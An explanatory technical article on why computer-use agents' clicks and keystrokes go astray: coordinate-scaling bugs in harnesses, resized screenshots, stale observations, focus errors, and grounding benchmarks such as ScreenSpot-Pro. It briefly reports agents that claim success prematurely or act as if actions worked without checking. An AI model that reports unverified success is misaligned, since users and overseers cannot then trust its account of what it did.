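# Misregistered clicks, input lag and coordinate errors in computer-use agents

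## How an agent's click or keystroke reaches a program, and where it can fail

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the same interface a person uses, on a desktop, in a browser or on a phone. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, reports that recent models score 78.7% to 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used set of desktop tasks, where the human reference score is 72.4%.

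The model acts on the computer through a harness, which is ordinary code that captures screenshots, converts coordinates and sends input. An action can therefore be right when the model chooses it but wrong or missing when the program should receive it, even without an attack. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the issue reports of 40 open-source agent applications and confirmed 335 failures in which the agent's view of the task no longer matched the live screen. In 119 of them, the software did the wrong thing without stopping or raising an error. The researchers began with 99 confirmed defects and then searched the other applications for the same mistakes. The total therefore shows how widely the mistakes have spread through these codebases, but it is a poor guide to how often a given click goes wrong.

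### One click, from screenshot to screenshot

An agent acts and receives screenshots in a cycle called the observe-act loop. Google's documentation for the Gemini models divides it into four steps: the developer's code sends the model a task and a screenshot, the model replies with an action, the code carries out the action, and the code captures a new screenshot and sends it back. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, and OpenAI's guide describe much the same cycle. All three allow several actions in one reply, so the model may click, type and press a key before it gets another screenshot.

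Take an agent that means to press a Save button. The harness captures the screen, and from that moment the picture begins to age. It then usually shrinks the picture, since models accept images only up to a certain size. Small labels blur, and there are now two coordinate frames in play, one for the real screen and one for the smaller copy. (A coordinate frame is the width, height and origin that give a pair of coordinates its meaning.)

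The model then turns a target such as "the Save button" into a point on the picture, a step called grounding. If the point lies beside the button, the model has made a grounding error. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents fail, applies that label only where the model's written reasoning shows that it had the right target in mind. An agent that clicks the centre of the Cancel button because it misread the screen has made a different mistake, which better aim would not fix.

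The harness now converts the model's point to a position on the real screen. Google's models give coordinates on a 1000-by-1000 grid whatever the shape of the screen, while Anthropic's use pixels of the screenshot. If the harness reads a correct point in the wrong coordinate system, the result is a scaling error. From the outside, this looks just like a grounding error because both cause misclicks, which are clicks that miss their intended target. Clevrr-Computer, a desktop agent that Shao and colleagues examined, gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 regardless of the real display. The mismatch can also arise outside the developer's own code. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes how the company's servers shrank oversized screenshots before the model received them, while the harness still treated the model's coordinates as positions in the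 original image.

The operating system then has to deliver the click. On Windows, a harness can call SendInput, which inserts artificial mouse and key events into the input stream. According to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, Windows lets an application inject input only into applications of equal or lower integrity level (roughly, privilege). When this rule blocks a call, neither the return value nor the error code shows that the rule was the cause.

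A click can also land at the right coordinates but reach the wrong window. Shao and colleagues describe the agent UI-TARS-desktop trying to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent had minimised its main interface to a small transparent status window that stayed on top of other windows. It entered the greeting in the text field, but its click on the send button landed on the status window, so the message was never sent. This is a dropped action, because the harness issued the click but the intended program never received it.

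A click that reaches the program can still fail if the program isn't ready to act on it. Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, a documentation page for the browser-automation library, lists what the library checks before it clicks an element: the element must be visible, no longer moving, enabled, and not covered by anything that would catch the click. For example, a Sign Up button might stay disabled while the site checks whether a user name is free. A harness that clicks at bare coordinates has no named element to check, so it can click the button while it is disabled, which does nothing. OpenAI's sample code restores some of this protection by looking up the target's current position just before clicking and refusing to click if the point is no longer inside it. This is easy in the sample because it permits clicks on only one control.

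The refusal in that code exists because screens move while models think. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, split a single step into four events: the screen changes, an observation reaches the agent, the decision becomes final, and the program receives the action. They distinguish four failures along the way:

- *Missed*: the evidence disappeared before the agent observed it.
- *Stale*: a newer observation was available, and the agent acted on an older one.
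- *Invalidated*: the action was right when the decision became final and wrong by the time it arrived.
- *Late*: the action arrived after the opportunity had closed.

The distinction matters because a faster model does not fix all four problems in the same way. An agent that keeps watching while it deliberates can avoid missing an event, but to avoid acting on a stale decision, it must also be able to revise that decision while it is pending.

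Last, the program redraws and the harness takes the next screenshot, possibly too soon. Aggarwal and colleagues show a run in which an agent opened a Save As dialog on an unusually fast harness. The dialog is missing from the first screenshot but appears in the second, although the agent did nothing in between. The first screenshot was stale, meaning it was taken before the last action took effect. Harnesses usually guard against this with a fixed pause. Google's sample code waits for the page to load and then for one more second, and Anthropic's waits half a second after a click. Both figures are guesses about how long a program needs, so the screenshot will still be stale if the program is slow enough.

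The messages returned after a click mostly don't show whether it worked. In OpenAI's interface, the status "completed" on a call means that the model has finished generating the call, but the developer's code has yet to run it. Anthropic accepts a bare "OK" as the result of a click. Shao and colleagues found that skyvern, a browser agent, marked an action as completed without checking the page again. For a screenshot-based agent, the next screenshot is usually the only real evidence of whether a click worked.

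### Typed text

Keystrokes have no coordinates, so typed text goes to whatever has keyboard focus, normally the element the last click selected. A misclick one step earlier therefore puts the text in the wrong place. Google's sample code for typing clicks the field, selects everything in it, deletes the selection and then types. If the click lands in a neighbouring field, the code deletes that field's contents and types the new text there.

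Focus can be wrong even when the agent hasn't misclicked. Among the applications Shao and colleagues studied, AppAgent typed on a phone before activating the chat field, and llama4-computer-use sent a query before activating the browser.

Typed characters can also be lost or changed before they reach the program. Shao and colleagues' collection also includes a case in which Clevrr-Computer dropped spaces during fast typing. Microsoft notes that SendInput does not reset the keyboard, so keys that are already down can interfere with later input. For example, a Shift key left down by an earlier step could turn digits into symbols. Typing errors tend to be visible on screen, which a missed click may not be, but a lost space is easy to overlook in a long paragraph, and a password field hides the characters typed into it.

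Grouping actions makes these failures harder to catch. Anthropic tells developers to run a group in order and stop at the first failure, since each action depends on the earlier ones having worked. This is sensible, but it covers only failures that the harness can detect. If a click lands slightly to the left of a text field, it raises no error, and the harness goes on to type the text.

### What an unchanged screen can mean

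If an agent clicks Submit and the next screenshot looks exactly like the last one, the agent can't tell from the screenshot alone whether the program received the click, so it can't know whether to click again.

| What happened to the first click | What an identical second click does |
|---|---|
| It never reached the program | Probably works |
| It landed beside the button | Misses again |
| It arrived, and the program is slow to respond | May submit the form twice |
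| It arrived at a dead or disabled control | Nothing, unless the control has since become active |
| It worked, with no visible effect | Repeats the effect, or reverses it |

The second row needs a small qualification. A scaling error sends the same point to the same wrong place every time, but after a grounding error, the model may output a slightly different point on the retry and happen to hit the target. A displaced click can also do harm if it hit another control whose effect has not yet appeared, because the retry then clicks that control again.

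Retrying a submission that already went through can cost money by duplicating a transaction. Shao and colleagues name redundant transactions as a consequence of stale screenshots, but do not count how often these occur. An action can also have an effect that the screen doesn't show. In *Lost in Recovery*, a study of how agents recover, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of an action that alters a hidden configuration file while the screenshot stays identical. They therefore don't judge recovery by appearance alone, but replay the rest of the task from the recovered state and check whether the result is still correct. An agent in the middle of real work cannot do this.

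Taking a screenshot can also undo the effect of a click. In computer_use_ootb, another agent in Shao and colleagues' collection, taking a screenshot collapsed the dropdown list that the agent had just opened. Every click had worked, but each screenshot showed a closed list, so the agent reopened it indefinitely.

Some simple tests narrow the possibilities. Waiting and then taking a second screenshot, without acting, can expose a slow program, as it did with the Save As dialog, but it can't rule out an even slower one. If the screenshot includes the mouse pointer, comparing its position with the target can expose a displaced click. The pointer coordinates that the harness reports can be misleading, because a harness that applies the same wrong scale factor in both directions will report exactly the coordinates the model specified.

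A changed screen is a better sign than an unchanged one, but it doesn't prove that the action succeeded. A misplaced click may have opened something else, or a notification may have appeared on its own. An effect check has to compare the new screen with what the action was supposed to produce.

### Noticing, diagnosing and correcting

Handling a failed action involves three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. Noticing means recognizing that the action did not do what it should have. Diagnosing means working out whether the input was lost, displaced, delayed or failed in some other way. Correcting means returning to a state where the agent can still finish the task, which may involve closing a dialog opened by mistake or restoring deleted text before trying again.

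Anthropic says that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking the results. It suggests a prompt telling the model to take a screenshot after each step, judge the outcome and, in the prompt's words, "If it didn't, try again." This covers noticing a failure but not diagnosing its cause. As the table above shows, trying again is the right response to a lost click but could do harm if the click was only delayed.

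An agent can fail to notice an error in more than one way. Choi and colleagues distinguish agents that misread the screen, for example by taking a closed dialog for an open one, from agents that assume a failed action succeeded. A sharper image of the screen might help with the first problem, but it is less clear that it would help with the second.

*CANDID* (2026), a study of agents that run on local models, gives evidence that noticing an error doesn't ensure that an agent corrects it. Most failures in the study were loops of repeated actions or premature claims of success, and agents often kept looping after a separate component told them they were doing so. By contrast, agents in Bang and colleagues' work rarely returned to a sound state unprompted, but succeeded more than ten times as often when a dedicated recovery procedure took over. However, that procedure supplied a picture of the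 state to return to, so it handled the detection and much of the diagnosis for the agent. Neither study is limited to input faults, since agents also loop and drift because they have a bad plan.

These failures matter more in tasks with more actions, because even a small miss rate compounds. Suppose a task needs 50 clicks, all of which must land, and each click independently has a 2% chance of missing. The chance that all 50 land is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. If the agent notices and corrects four in five misses without adding any risk of failure, the uncorrected miss rate falls to 0.4%, and the chance of finishing with no uncorrected misses rises to 0.996<sup>50</sup>, or about 82%.

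In general, if an agent's miss rate is *m*, and it notices a share *n* of its misses and corrects a share *c* of those it notices, the remaining miss rate is *m*(1 − *nc*). Because *n* and *c* matter only through their product, an agent that notices every miss but can repair only half of them finishes at roughly 60% in this example, the same as an agent that notices half and repairs all of those.

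Fifty steps is a plausible length for a task, although not every step is a click. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 56 steps per OSWorld task at its low reasoning setting and about 32 at medium. It took more steps at the low setting partly because it repeated actions that had already failed.

The example's weakness is that it assumes misses are independent. Some probably are, such as a model's occasional slip on a tiny icon, but a scaling error can displace nearly every click in a session by a similar amount or proportion. Retrying then achieves almost nothing, while diagnosing and correcting the error once fixes every click that follows.

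## Developer documents and bug reports: clicks displaced by coordinate scaling

Most evidence about scaling errors comes from people who build agents. It consists of model makers' documentation, bug reports, and one evaluation whose designers found these errors in their own results.

### What the numbers in a click refer to

Depending on the model, a pair of coordinates can mean a position on a fixed grid, a pixel on the screen, or a pixel in a resized screenshot.

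Google's Gemini models use the 1000-by-1000 grid. In Google's sample reply, the model clicks a search box at (450, 120), which is pixel (648, 108) in the sample's 1440-by-900 browser window. If a harness skips the conversion, it clicks 198 pixels too far left and 12 too low. Google's page could cause this mistake, because at one point it describes the output as "pixel coordinates scaled to the height and width of the screen". Browserless, a company that hosts browsers for agents, says skipping the conversion is the most common mistake when moving an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic to Gemini, but gives no count.

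OpenAI's sample code opens a 1024 by 768 browser window, takes a screenshot of the same size, and passes the model's pixel coordinates to the mouse without scaling them. This works as long as the window and screenshot are the same size. To keep the sizes equal on larger screens, OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends sending screenshots at "original" detail, which preserves up to 10.24 million pixels. That is enough for a 4K screen (3840 by 2160), which has about 8.3 million.

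Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* defines Claude's coordinates as pixels in the image that Claude processes, after any resizing. These match the screenshot the harness sent unless it was too large, in which case they refer to a smaller image that the harness never had. After zooming in on a region, Claude still gives coordinates in the full screenshot. Anthropic's separate browser tool has its own coordinate frame, so a harness that runs both tools has to track which frame each call uses.

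One formula covers all of these conventions:

*screen x* = *left edge* + *model x* × (*screen width* ÷ *frame width*)

The left edge and screen width describe the part of the screen the screenshot covers, in the units the mouse uses. The frame width is 1000 for Gemini and the width of the processed picture for Claude. The vertical formula is the same but uses the top edge and the heights. A wrong ratio and a wrong edge displace clicks in different patterns, which helps distinguish the two errors.

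### Pictures that shrink on the way to the model

In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic attributes inaccurate clicks at high resolutions mainly to a mismatch between the image sent and the image processed. It cites internal experiments but gives no figures, so its ranking of causes is hard to check.

Because the servers silently shrink oversized screenshots, the guide advises having the harness shrink them first and scale the model's coordinates back up. It suggests 1280 by 720 pixels, about 80% of the pixel allowance, for the Claude 4.6 family and 1920 by 1080 for Opus 4.7.

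Later models have kept Opus 4.7's limits. Anthropic's *Vision*, the current documentation on images, puts "Claude 4.7 and later models" in one high-resolution tier and all older models in a standard tier. The guide states the limit on total size in megapixels, but *Vision* now states it as a number of 28-by-28-pixel patches, counting a partly filled patch as a whole one.

| Models | Longest side | Total size, May 2026 guide | Total size, current documentation |
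|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 family, including Haiku 4.5 | 1,568 pixels | 1.15 megapixels | 1,568 patches |
| Opus 4.7 | 2,576 pixels | 3.75 megapixels | 4,784 patches |
| Later models | 2,576 pixels | Not covered | 4,784 patches |

The two ways of counting give slightly different sizes. For the 4.6 family, a 2560-by-1440 screenshot shrinks to about 1430 by 804 under the megapixel figure and to 1456 by 819 under the patch rule. If a harness leaves the shrinking to the servers and converts coordinates using the first size when the second is correct, its clicks land nearly 2% too far from the top-left corner, or about 36 pixels too far right for a target at *x* = 2000. A developer who considers only the limit on the longest side makes a bigger error, because that limit alone would give 1568 by 882.

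Shrinking the screenshot first avoids this only if the result is small enough. For Opus 4.7, the guide's megapixel formula reduces a 2560-by-1600 screenshot to 2449 by 1530. That fills 88 by 55 patches, or 4,840, which is over the current limit of 4,784. If the servers shrink it again under the patch rule, to 2420 by 1512, a click near the right side of the screen lands almost 30 pixels short. The same formula leaves enough room under the lower limits of the 4.6 family to avoid the problem.

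The current version of Anthropic's tool does not accept a declared display size. According to Anthropic, it rejects oversized screenshots with an error instead of silently shrinking them. Developers can use an optional setting to get the same behaviour for images sent outside the tool. The harness still has to scale coordinates back up to the real screen, so the change prevents only part of the problem.

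Many models also still accept the earlier tool, and switching models while using it can bring the fault back. A high-resolution model receives a 1920-by-1080 screenshot at full size, but a standard-tier model receives it scaled down to 1456 by 819. A developer who switches from Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 4.6 to save money could therefore displace every click by changing only the model's name in the harness.

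### Reading the pattern of misses

Anthropic's guide includes a table for diagnosing misclicks by their pattern. In condensed form:

| Pattern | Causes the guide lists |
|---|---|
| Clicks consistently offset in one direction | Declared size differs from the picture; silent shrinking; picture placed before the instruction |
| Clicks near the target but off it | Tiny target; detail lost from a 4K screen; distorted proportions |
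| Clicks on the wrong element | Ambiguous instruction; similar elements nearby; an interface too complex for one instruction |
| Poor accuracy everywhere | Oversized screenshots; heavy compression; resolution too low |

It is misleading to describe clicks displaced by a scaling error as "consistently offset". An example is the 2560-by-1440 screen discussed earlier, with full-size screenshots going to a 4.6-family model. This example assumes that the model answers in the 1456-by-819 frame and that nobody converts its coordinates.

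| Target on the screen | Where the click lands | Distance missed |
|---|---|---|
| (2000, 1000) | (1138, 569) | 964 pixels |
| (200, 100) | (114, 57) | 96 pixels |

(With the guide's megapixel figure, the first click would land near (1117, 559) instead.) Every click lands up and to the left of its target, about 43% of the way back towards the top-left corner, so the miss grows in proportion to the target's distance from that corner. The agent may hit a large button near the corner and miss everything else.

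Adding a constant to every click would correct a constant offset, but it doesn't correct a scaling error. A developer who measures the error at (2000, 1000) and adds 862 pixels across and 431 down to every click fixes only that target. A click meant for (200, 100) now lands near (976, 488), about nine times as far from its target as before.

A real constant offset comes from the edge, the other part of the formula. If a harness captures one window whose top-left corner is at (300, 150) and treats the coordinates as positions on the whole screen, every click lands 300 pixels too far left and 150 too high. Clicking two known points that are far apart distinguishes the two faults. Equal errors suggest a wrong edge, and errors that grow from one point to the other suggest a wrong ratio. If both faults occur together, two points are still enough to work out the ratio and the edge on each axis.

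The guide says that the model gives coordinates in the frame the developer declared, while Anthropic's current documentation says that coordinates refer to the processed picture. When these frames differ, a model's coordinates might not match either one exactly, and the misses would then be less regular than the worked example and the table suggest.

There is also no obvious reason why placing the picture before the instruction would push clicks in one direction. Anthropic still recommends putting the instruction first because it improves accuracy, but the current version of its table no longer lists the order as a cause of offset clicks.

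### Doubled pixels and second monitors

High-density displays introduce another ratio. On a Mac with a Retina screen, the operating system may place the mouse on a grid of 1440 by 900 points while a screenshot of the same screen measures 2880 by 1800 pixels. If the harness uses screenshot pixels as mouse positions, a click meant for (400, 300) lands at (800, 600), and clicks meant for the right or lower half of the screen fall beyond the screen's edge. For these displays, Anthropic tells developers to convert coordinates to screenshot pixels and then divide by the display's scale factor, which is 2 here.

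A harness that omits both conversions can look almost correct. Suppose it sends the 2880-by-1800 screenshot to a standard-tier model through the earlier tool. Under the patch rule, the servers shrink the screenshot to 1389 by 868, close to the 1440-by-900 space that the mouse uses. A click meant for (1200, 600) then lands at about (1157, 579), close enough to hit a wide button but not a toolbar icon. Someone watching the agent would probably blame the model's aim, and would find the harness's mistake only after comparing several misses.

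Extra monitors mostly change where a screen's coordinates begin. The operating system typically arranges all screens on one global desktop, so a screen to the right of a 1920-pixel-wide main monitor begins at *x* = 1920. If the harness captures only the second screen and doesn't add 1920, every click lands on the main monitor. An agent-building library documented in Simular's *Class* requires the developer to declare whether coordinates are image pixels or normalised values, then converts them into physical pixels on the global desktop. This puts the conversion in one place, although the developer can still declare the wrong type.

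### When the conversion is right but the target is too small

Scaling coordinates correctly does not restore detail lost when a screenshot is shrunk. Anthropic's example is a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen, which shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280-by-720 screenshot. Each screenshot pixel is as wide as three screen pixels, so if the model aims 3 pixels to one side of the checkbox's centre, the click lands 9 pixels from the centre on the screen and misses. At the largest screenshot size that Opus 4.7 accepts, the checkbox is nearly 11 pixels wide, and a click aimed 3 pixels off centre still hits it.

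Anthropic suggests making the controls larger, capturing the screen at a lower density, using the keyboard for tiny targets, or letting the model zoom in before it clicks. The company also lists three techniques that brought no consistent gain in its internal tests:

- splitting the screenshot into tiles and sending them separately;
- drawing a grid with coordinates over the screenshot;
- changing the algorithm that shrinks it.

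Anthropic reports identical results for the common shrinking algorithms and warns that results for the other two techniques may vary by situation. It published no scores or task descriptions, so these findings are a reason to try other fixes first, but they don't show that tiles or grids fail for other models.

### What bug reports add

Documentation covers the mistakes that model makers expect, while bug reports show what developers shipped. The study by Shao and colleagues has the most detail on these bug reports.

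Clevrr-Computer always reports a 1920-by-1080 screen to its model, so a developer who tests on a display of that size may not notice a scaling error before release. On other displays, clicks will miss if the model answers in the reported coordinates and the harness does not convert them. On a 2560-by-1440 display, a click meant for a target at (2000, 1000) would land at (1500, 750). On a 1366-by-768 laptop, a click meant for a target at (1000, 500) would be sent beyond the right edge of the screen.

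Other coordinate defects in the collection vary in seriousness. In UI-TARS-desktop, one component rounds coordinates in JavaScript and another in Python. JavaScript rounds 100.5 up to 101, while Python rounds it to the nearest even number, 100. A one-pixel difference would rarely change what a click hits. In autoMate, the harness replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with one of 500, so any click grouped with that scroll would land on a layout that had moved 300 pixels too far. The desktop assistant pywinassistant crashed when its model wrote "x=331 y=79" without a comma. A crash is easier to notice than a displaced click because it stops the agent.

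These reports are good evidence of how the failures happen, since Shao and colleagues confirmed each one from developers' fixes or by reproducing it, but they are weak evidence of how often the failures happen. From about 2,000 issue reports, the researchers kept 208 candidates. They built 62 tasks from the unresolved ones and ran each task 20 times, excluding failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment. This procedure is more likely to capture faults that can be reproduced reliably, such as a fixed screen size, than occasional slips. The researchers later searched the other applications only for mistakes already confirmed from an issue report, so the collection would miss any kind of mistake that nobody had reported.

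The study also has no total number of clicks, so the share that were misplaced can't be calculated. Shao and colleagues found target-grounding defects, a category that includes drifting coordinate conventions, in 38% of the applications, but one of these applications might misplace every click or none, depending on the user's screen.

The researchers also built a program that searches source code for missing checks. It found 86 of 112 known defects in another 20 applications. It did less well on target-grounding errors, partly because the relevant conventions are spread across several files, so the code that shrinks a screenshot and the code that clicks can each look correct when read alone.

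Individual user reports often don't identify the cause. *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum about building a Chrome extension, describes click coordinates that don't match an 810-by-812 browser view, even though the request declared that size. A wrong scaling ratio, coordinates measured from the wrong edge, or poor aim by the model could each explain the mismatch. A list of intended and actual click positions would narrow down the cause.

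### An evaluation that read GPT-5 in the wrong frame

Scaling errors can also distort research on models. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested how well 19 models locate interface elements from spatial instructions, and also ran some of them on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional software. In the first GPT-5 run, the coordinates were far too small for the screenshots. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's servers had shrunk each screenshot to roughly 1024 pixels on its longer side and that the model had given coordinates for the smaller image.

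Their records give a rare count of how many predictions a frame error can affect. On ScreenSpot-Pro, about 1,500 of GPT-5's 1,581 predictions (95%) needed rescaling, as did 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's (82%). These counts include every prediction in the wrong frame, whether or not rescaling turned it into a hit. They come from tests with large screenshots and a harness that did not yet convert coordinates, so the same shares can't be assumed to hold for agents in ordinary use.

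The frame error also made GPT-5 look as if it were ignoring its instructions. The benchmark pairs instructions that differ in one relation, such as "left of" and "right of", and checks whether the model gives nearly the same point for both. Jahin and Parvez count two points as nearly the same if the distance between them is less than 10% of the screenshot's shorter side. Coordinates from a shrunken frame lie closer together, so more pairs met that test. Rescaling reduced the share of GPT-5's failed pairs in this category from 41% to 24%.

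The researchers' example is less convincing than the overall counts. GPT-5 predicted (662, 541) for a target between (1774, 1586) and (2113, 1618) on a 3840-by-2160 screenshot. Scaling up from a frame 1024 pixels wide gives about (2483, 2029), which is still several hundred pixels outside the target. A frame about 1,300 pixels wide would put the point inside the target. One prediction isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5 also misjudged the target's position or the frame was a different size from the one the researchers inferred.

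To correct for the scaling, the researchers shrank every picture to at most 1,500 pixels on its longer side before sending it, then scaled the answer back up. For OpenAI's models, they also resent the reduced pictures to check that no further scaling was needed. But a widescreen picture 1,500 pixels wide still exceeds Anthropic's limits for Sonnet 4.6, and the servers would shrink it again to 1,456 by 819. If the researchers used the full 1,500 pixels and Sonnet answered in the smaller picture's coordinates, an error of about 3% remained after the fix. In their example, where the target is only 32 pixels tall, that error would have put a perfectly aimed answer about 47 pixels too high, and it would have been counted as the model's miss.

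## Benchmarks and model analysis: clicks aimed at the wrong point

A click can miss even when the harness converts every coordinate correctly, because the model may have named the wrong point. Researchers measure these errors with single-click benchmarks. Each test item has a screenshot, an instruction such as "open the print settings", and a box marking the control the instruction refers to. The model receives the screenshot and the instruction and replies with one point. A point inside the box is a hit, and the model's score is its share of hits. The test never sends a click to a running program.

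ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, two standard benchmarks of this type, differ mainly in screen resolution and in how much of the screen a target fills. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 items from phones, desktops and websites. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items from desktop programs such as CAD and scientific software, some on 3840-by-2160 screens.

*Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on ScreenSpot-v2. The best, UI-Venus-1.5-8B, scored 96.3%, though models outside that group may score higher. On ScreenSpot-Pro, *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) cited scores of up to 80.5% in April, and newer models may have passed that. The difference is clearer when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each scored about 93% on ScreenSpot-v2 but about 55% on ScreenSpot-Pro when *CONCLICK*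 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them.

Resolution probably explains much of that gap. A button 32 pixels wide takes up 1/60 of the width of a 1920-pixel screen but only 1/120 of a 3840-pixel one, so the model has to place its click twice as precisely relative to the screen. How much the software relies on icons matters too. In *GUI-C2*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that hits 61.6% of ScreenSpot-Pro's text targets but only 21.7% of its icons. Icons tend to be small and have no words for the model to match against the instruction, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

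### Where the wrong clicks land

Zhang and colleagues collected 161,640 predictions from ten open models on five datasets. They used OmniParser-v2 to find the buttons, icons and text in each screenshot, then checked whether each wrong click fell on one of these elements or on empty background. Depending on the dataset, about 74% to 88% of wrong clicks fell on another element.

On crowded screens, some off-target clicks would hit another element by chance. The researchers calculated that if the same clicks had fallen at random outside the target, typically 23% to 39% would have hit an element. The detection program also makes mistakes, but two people who reviewed 100 of the clicks it had helped label as off target agreed with 92 of the labels.

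A click on the wrong element could still be a small slip if the elements are close together. To separate slips from larger errors, Zhang and colleagues drew a rectangle around each target, three times the target's width and height. Clicks on elements outside this rectangle were the largest group of errors for every model on every dataset, so many errors look like choices of the wrong control.

The rectangle is a rough test because it shrinks with the target. Around an icon 16 pixels wide, it extends 16 pixels beyond each edge, so a click that lands two icons away on a tight toolbar counts as far away even though it is only 32 pixels off. Slips do happen, since wrong clicks were at least 2.7 times as dense inside the rectangle as outside it.

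Agreement between models is better evidence that they choose the wrong control. On 55% to 79% of the items that at least two models got wrong, two or more of them clicked the same wrong element. Random slips would rarely land on the same element. Some of the agreement may be inherited, though, because GTA1-7B's developers started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which is also among the ten models.

These results don't include the written reasoning that Choi and colleagues relied on, so they don't show whether a model that clicked the wrong button misinterpreted the instruction or chose the right button and got its position wrong.

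Where a click lands can matter more to the user than why it landed there. A click on the background often does nothing, and the agent can try again, but Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks "Pay now" on an invoice instead of "Review details". A model with a better score can click wrong elements more often. GUI-Libra-8B hit 54.8% of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets and UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 49.7%, but GUI-Libra put 38.2% of its clicks on wrong elements, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS.

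The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs consisting of a target and the wrong element that other models had clicked, rewarding it for preferring the target. They call this method ConClick. It raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score by 11.3 points, but the breakdown of errors is surprising. (The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

| Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro | Hits | Wrong element | Background or unusable answer |
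|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary training, same number of random examples | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
| ConClick training | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |

Ordinary training accounts for nearly half of the gain. ConClick targets wrong-element clicks, but these fell by only 3.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the last column. On OSWorld-G, another desktop benchmark, the drop in wrong-element clicks made up 5.1 of the 6.9 points gained, which is closer to the method's aim. Mistakes in choosing between similar controls on a dense professional screen seem harder to reduce through training.

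### Clicks that miss the box and still work

Some clicks that these benchmarks count as misses would have done what the instruction asked. In an online shop, a product's photo and title usually open the same page, and clicking a checkbox's label usually ticks the checkbox. In each case, the benchmark's box covers only one of the two places that work.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens by carrying out the clicks. Their program loads a web page, moves the pointer to the model's chosen point, records the page, clicks, waits and records the page again. It classifies the outcome as a move to another page, a new window, a request to the server, a dialog, a visible change or no effect. A click counts as correct if its outcome matches that of clicking the target. The program blocks moves to other pages and any request that could alter data on the server, so every click starts from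 the same state.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two self-hosted sites. Clicks outside the box had the intended outcome 18% to 21% of the time on Gitea, a code-hosting site, and 30% to 38% of the time on Oscar, an online shop. Counting these clicks as correct raised each model's accuracy by about two points.

The instructions might have inflated those shares because they quoted the target's text, and a page may contain two links with the same text. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each instruction as a task a user might give. For example, "Click the link '1.25.0'" became a request to open the admin configuration page. With the rewritten instructions, 14.3% of rejected clicks worked on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar, so repeated text explains only part of the effect.

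Comparing outcomes can also produce errors. The researchers checked 30 targets where their program's result differed from the box and found two false alarms. In one, the Delete links for three different labels opened the same confirmation dialog, so the program treated them as equivalent. An agent that clicked the wrong link and confirmed the dialog would have deleted the wrong label.

ScreenSpot-v2 contains only screenshots, so the researchers could not run its clicks. They instead judged 360 rejected clicks by eye, without seeing which model had made each one. Of the clicks they could classify, 6.4% would have worked. The share was 14.4% on web pages and about 1% on phone and desktop screens, where a control usually has only one place to click.

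The correction to each model's score ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 points. GTA1-7B's score changes the most, rising from 93.4% to 95.2%. UI-Venus rises from 96.3% to 96.9%, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.7. These corrections are uncertain, since GTA1-7B's depends on eight clicks out of 30, but they are large compared with the differences that researchers report. Across 29 recent papers, the median gap between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size was 1.15 points. Repeating training with a different random seed moved scores on this benchmark by up to 2.6 points, so a one-point lead at the top may mean very little.

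Zhang and colleagues found fewer misjudged clicks. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to review 500 screenshots with wrong-element clicks, and it classified 94% as real errors. The two studies may be compatible, because Zhang's datasets include a lot of desktop software, where Yuan and colleagues also found few misjudged clicks. The correction for web pages therefore shouldn't be applied to ScreenSpot-Pro.

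### Changing the page or the instruction

A benchmark that uses each screenshot only once, with one instruction, can't show whether a model understood the layout or relied on where controls like the target usually appear. Two studies tested this by changing one thing at a time.

Wang and colleagues built their test, GUI-Perturbed, from 390 steps in saved copies of real web pages. They rendered each page in four versions: unchanged, restyled with the buttons in a different order, zoomed out to 70%, and with smaller text. Each version came with a direct instruction, which names the control (such as a Submit button), and a relational one, which describes its position (such as the button above "Email"). They reviewed every step by hand and rejected it if any of its four versions had a wrong bounding box or an ambiguous instruction.

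They tested three models that share a base model and differ only in later training. The table gives each model's hit rate, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

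On the unchanged pages, scores were 27 to 56 points lower with the relational instruction, which identified a control by its position instead of its name. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training on interfaces, which made it better at finding named controls but worse at finding controls by position. GTA1-7B, which was then trained further by rewarding successful clicks, was better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B at finding controls by position.

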